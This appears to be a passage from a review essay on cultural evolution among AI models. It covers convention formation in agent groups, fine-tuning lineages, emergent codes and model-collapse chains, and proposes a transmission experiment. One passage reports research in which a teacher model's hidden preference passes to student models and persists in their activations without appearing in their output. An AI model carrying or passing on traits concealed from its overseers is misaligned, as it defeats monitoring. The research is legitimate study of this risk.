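In a later experiment, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had people choose ten moves through a network of rewards, where the best strategy was to accept early losses. They set up 15 populations of only people and 15 in which three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Later players could choose whom to copy from the previous generation, knowing each candidate's score but not whether it was human. Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy. In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, people in all four later generations used it, although there were no machines after the first generation.

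The experiment shows that a machine can start a tradition, though a printed strategy guide might have started the same one. The learners were people and the machines were game-playing programs rather than language models, so the experiment doesn't answer Farrell and colleagues' objection to models as learners. Models now train on one another's output, which printing presses can't do, and this does answer the objection. It still holds for a laboratory with one model, but it is much weaker where many different models exist, affect one another and compete for users.

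### What counts as a generation

Even where models do form a population, the theory measures speed in generations, and a generation of models could be several things. It could be a release, such as a company's new flagship model, or a fine-tuned descendant of an existing model. It could also be one link in a chain where each model trains on the previous one's output, or a single round of conversation between models.

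How quickly a trait appears to turn over depends on what counts as a generation. Suppose that the share of models that open their answers with a compliment falls from 80 to 40 percent in a year. In that year each developer releases two models, the longest line of fine-tuned descendants grows by ten, and a group of models plays 1,000 rounds of a game. The habit loses 29 percent of its share per generation if generations are releases, 7 percent if they are fine-tuning steps, and 0.07 percent if they are rounds of the game. The choice can also change how transmission is classified. A source released in the same year as the learner is a peer if generations are releases, but could be its parent if they are fine-tuning steps.

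In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early simulation in which generations of agents represented model releases. Twelve agents, all run on the same language model, each began with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, a donor gave some of its units to a partner, who received twice the amount given. The six richest agents then survived, and six new ones wrote their strategies after seeing the survivors' strategies. The simulation ran for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes admit that the boundary between generations is artificial, because real companies don't release their models on the same day.

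The new agents learned from successful elders, which makes this oblique transmission with a bias towards success. The path and the amount of exposure were the same for every model, but the results differed greatly. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents developed ways to reward generosity and punish free-riders, while Gemini 1.5 Flash groups accumulated little and GPT-4o groups became less trusting. These models are old, so their ranking no longer matters, but the comparison shows that cultural change can depend heavily on the learner when the path is fixed.

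### Families of fine-tuned models

The best evidence on descendants is the family trees that Laufer and colleagues drew for models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over several generations. Most lines of descent were short, and only two of the model's 18 children had children of their own.

Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing the descriptions that developers publish with their models. Of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, 15 percent had different licences and 23 percent had different listed tasks, such as translation or text generation. If these rates held in every generation and no change was reversed, only 44 percent of lines would still have the founder's licence after five generations, and only 46 percent would still have its task after three.

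These traits changed faster than the textbook prediction for transmission from parents would suggest. Licences also tended to change in one direction, from restrictive ones, such as those for Google's Gemma models, to permissive ones, such as Apache 2.0. A single ranking of the 20 most common licences gives the right direction for 84 percent of the changes between them. Models also moved from supporting many languages towards supporting only English, and a child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

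Because of this shared direction, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would make siblings less similar to each other than to their parent. For example, if each child independently kept its parent's licence 85 percent of the time, two siblings would both keep it only 72 percent of the time. Siblings can match each other more closely only if they tend to change in the same way, as they would if every child of a Gemma model switched to Apache 2.0.

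When different model families change in the same direction, it suggests an influence from outside the family. About 30 percent of derived models have documentation that contains the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues think this text comes from the software that developers use for fine-tuning. If so, this is one-to-many transmission. Thousands of developers are copying one template, and it influences their documentation more than what the parent model's developer wrote.

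These rates, however, measure changes in how models are described, not in how they behave. A developer chooses the licence when uploading the model, and the weights don't affect that choice. A child model could keep all its parent's habits of answering while its licence, task and documentation changed. The rates are also per step of fine-tuning, not per year, so a family in which developers fine-tune one another's models every week would change faster than one with the same rates and one step a year.

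### Groups of models that interact

Peer transmission is easier to observe when models play together. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) formed groups of 24 agents, all run on the same model. In every game, two randomly drawn agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five games but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

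With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by round 15. Groups run on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement in a similar number of rounds. How the agents responded to each result explains much of the speed. In a version with two letters, agents run on Llama 3.1 kept their letter after 99.4 percent of matches and switched after 97.3 percent of mismatches. A letter that was already common therefore matched more often and gained more users.

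The textbook prediction is only half right here, because the habit spread quickly among peers but did not then turn over. Once a group had agreed on a letter, it kept that letter for as long as the researchers ran the game. No agent had a record of more than five games, so the agents soon had no record of how they had reached agreement. The convention survived because they renewed it each time they played.

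Ashery and colleagues overturned conventions by adding agents that always used the other of two letters. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent (16 in a group of 24). Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25 percent. A few individuals that never change their own habit can therefore quickly change the habit of a population.

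The wide range depended partly on which letter the group had started with. In one test, agents run on Llama 3.1 chose Q and M about equally often in their first game and developed a preference only after some play. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 percent of the time, while an agent with the reverse record chose Q only 45 percent of the time. When the researchers started Llama 3.1 groups on Q, the weaker letter, the groups abandoned it without any planted agents. The agents learned the convention from their peers, but their shared weights affected which convention could last.

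Critics replied that these results could be data leakage, meaning the models might be repeating what they had read about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original researchers, cites the unequal success of equivalent letters and the tipping points. The unequal success is the stronger evidence, because a model could have read that committed minorities overturn conventions, but it is hard to see where it would have read that the letter M is more successful than Q.

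In a human group, old members also leave and new ones arrive. *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents that had to treat an imaginary alien. One agent saw the symptoms and the other knew the remedies, and every character they sent used up time. When the pairs could also discuss their performance between rounds, the stronger models often invented compact codes. One pair used "@L12gA" in place of a long instruction about sounding a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces. The researchers created the pressure to be brief, but nobody taught the agents these codes, whereas Farrell and colleagues credit individual people with creating new beliefs and values.

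After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced the agent that saw the symptoms. The newcomer saw 0, 1, 5 or 10 of the earlier rounds, but not the discussions in which the original pair had defined its terms. The new pair then played 11 rounds. Success rose with the number of earlier rounds the newcomer had seen, even though the path of transmission stayed the same.

Some codes also survived better than others. With one code, the original pair succeeded in 85 percent of rounds and a pair with a newcomer succeeded in 97 percent. With another, success fell from 94 percent for the original pair to 55 percent with a newcomer. Newcomers could ask their partners about terms they didn't understand (one sent "P7?"), and they asked less often about terms they could work out from the parts. A model in SFT can't ask questions, so a code that newcomers can learn through conversation might be harder to pass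 on through demonstrations.

Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, never developed a code in these tests, but when it joined as a newcomer it had some success with codes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had invented. A population can therefore change even if most of its members never innovate, provided they can learn from the few that do. In the equations, a single teacher can speed up change only when, as here, the teacher is more innovative than the pupils.

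In all of these games, the agents learned from text in their prompts and their weights stayed the same, so a new conversation would begin without the convention or the code unless somebody copied the record into it. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that named objects in images. They updated the networks' weights after each interaction and found that more widely shared languages were easier to learn. For language models whose weights change between generations, the evidence comes from chains.

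### Chains of models trained on model output

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, studied what happens when each new model trains on text written by the previous one. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 50,000 passages, had it write 50,000 new ones, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on those. They continued to the tenth generation and ran each version of the experiment five times. Mistral 7B gave similar results.

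The table shows two of their measures. The first is the fall in irregular verb forms, such as "wrung". The second, which they call systematicity, is higher when sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures, and ordinary human text scores 0.43 on it. In the filtered version, a larger model scored the passages and the researchers kept the best 70 percent.

| Generation | Fall in irregular verb forms, unfiltered | Systematicity, unfiltered | Systematicity, filtered |
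|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 11.2% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 21.6% | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 30.4% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 42.7% | 0.31 | 0.48 |

How fast a form disappeared depended mainly on how common it was. Guo and colleagues divided 50 sentence constructions into quarters by frequency and measured the diversity within each. After ten generations, the rarest quarter had 32 percent of its original diversity and the most common quarter had 88 percent. The average loss per generation was about 11 percent for the rare constructions and 1 percent for the common ones. Among verbs, "wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" was still in use in the tenth.

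Sampling explains part of this. If a construction appears in one passage in 50,000 on average, a new set of 50,000 passages has about a 37 percent chance of containing none. Guo and colleagues also generated text at a temperature of 0.8, which favours common choices. If a model chooses a form over a single alternative 1 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, the calculated rate at 0.8 is only 0.3 percent. Systematicity still rose and fell when they set the temperature to 1, but more slowly, so the lower temperature is only part of the cause.

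The learner's own tendencies matter as well. When Guo and colleagues began with artificial text that was already highly regular, systematicity started at 0.52 instead of 0.41, but the two chains ended at 0.33 and 0.31. They relate this to a mathematical result of Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish, who proved that a chain of learners of a certain ideal kind converges on what the learners expected before they saw any data. A simplified equation shows why. Suppose that each model's behavior is a mixture of what its training text shows, with weight λ, and what the base model would do anyway, with weight 1 − λ. If the base model has a habit with frequency b, then after n generations the frequency is

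pₙ = b + λⁿ(p₀ − b)

Because λ is less than 1, the second term shrinks towards zero, and the starting point p₀ matters less with each generation. The owl chains of Vo and colleagues give a rough value for λ. The base model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers, so b is close to zero, and the fall from 55.6 to 21.1 percent between the first and tenth students implies that λ is about 0.90. At that rate, a habit's frequency halves every six to seven generations.

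But Vo and colleagues also found that a trait can persist in a model without appearing in what it writes, so counting only written mentions can make turnover look complete when it isn't. When they removed the models' standard instruction, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction. Adding one of these students' shifts to an untreated model's activations made that model mention owls, even without the instruction.

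*Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023), a review, calls chains of this kind vertical. The textbook prediction is that they should be conservative, but the rare forms disappeared quickly, probably because each model had only one source and no other source could reintroduce a form once it was dropped. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work that prevented this kind of collapse by keeping the old data alongside the new, which they compare to learning from many speakers. More sources can therefore protect an old variant from accidental loss, although in the equations for peers they speed up the spread of a new variant that learners prefer.

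The quality filter also slowed the loss of irregular verb forms, which fell by 15.3 percent over ten generations instead of 42.7 percent. Keeping a random 70 percent of passages did not improve systematicity compared with keeping all of them. Developers can therefore slow or direct turnover by screening demonstrations, without changing who writes them. Real models also rarely form a single closed chain, since developers mix in human text and demonstrations from other laboratories.

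### A comparison with equal exposure

No study appears to have compared the parental, teacher and peer paths between language models while keeping exposure equal. The review *Models of symbol emergence in communication* contrasts vertical chains with horizontal games between a sender and a receiver, but these differ in more than path, because players in a game find out whether a message worked, while the chains in the review have no receiver. Toquebiau and colleagues note that earlier neural-network versions of such chains had only one agent in each generation. Comparing Guo and colleagues' chains with Ashery and colleagues' groups would be no fairer, because a model in the chains has one source and trains on 50,000 passages, while a model in the groups has 23 possible partners and sees five games in its prompt.

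A fair experiment could use populations of 24 small language models. The trait would be a choice between two made-up words for ending an answer, which the base models find equally likely. Six of the first 24 models would use one word and the other 18 would use its rival. Every model in the next generation would start as a fresh copy of a base model and receive two lessons of 1,000 demonstrations, each written by one source. The first lesson would always come from a randomly chosen older model with the same base, and only the second would differ:

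| Path | Source of the second lesson |
|---|---|
| Parental | Another older model with the same base |
| Teacher | An older model with a different base |
| Peer | A new model with a different base, which has just had its own first lesson |

Each population would contain 24 models. The teacher and peer populations would have 12 from each of two separately pretrained bases. Each parental population would use only one base, with half of these populations using the first base and half the second. Every learner would have two sources, 2,000 demonstrations and the same order of training. The order has to be fixed because the later lesson may have more influence, and because a peer can't teach before it has learned anything. The parental and teacher paths differ only in whether the source shares the learner's base, and the teacher and peer paths differ only in whether the source is older.

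The sources should generate text at a temperature close to zero, so that each passes on only its more common word. Otherwise, a model trained equally on two sources that favor different words would use both, and models trained on its output would mix them further. If each model averaged two randomly chosen sources, the variance between models would halve every generation. The whole population would soon use the same mixture, and neither word would replace the other. This doesn't happen in the human equations because each child adopts one variant or the other.

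The experimenter would run many populations on each path until all 24 models used the same word, then compare how many generations this took. If nothing favours either word, the rarer one should become universal in about a quarter of populations on every path, matching its starting share. If peers are no faster than teachers, the speed usually credited to peers probably comes from exposure. The experimenter could check this by letting each new model learn from five peers instead of one. If only the parental populations differ, the cause is probably the shared base. If peers are faster even with equal exposure, that would be the first direct evidence from models for the textbook prediction.

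A word learned from a peer would have been copied one more time than a word learned from an older model, because the peer has only just learned it. The extra copy gives errors another chance to enter, and the experimenter could measure them by counting how often a learner ends up with a word that neither of its sources used. Reporting the results per demonstration as well as per generation would let other researchers compare the speeds without agreeing on what counts as a generation of models.
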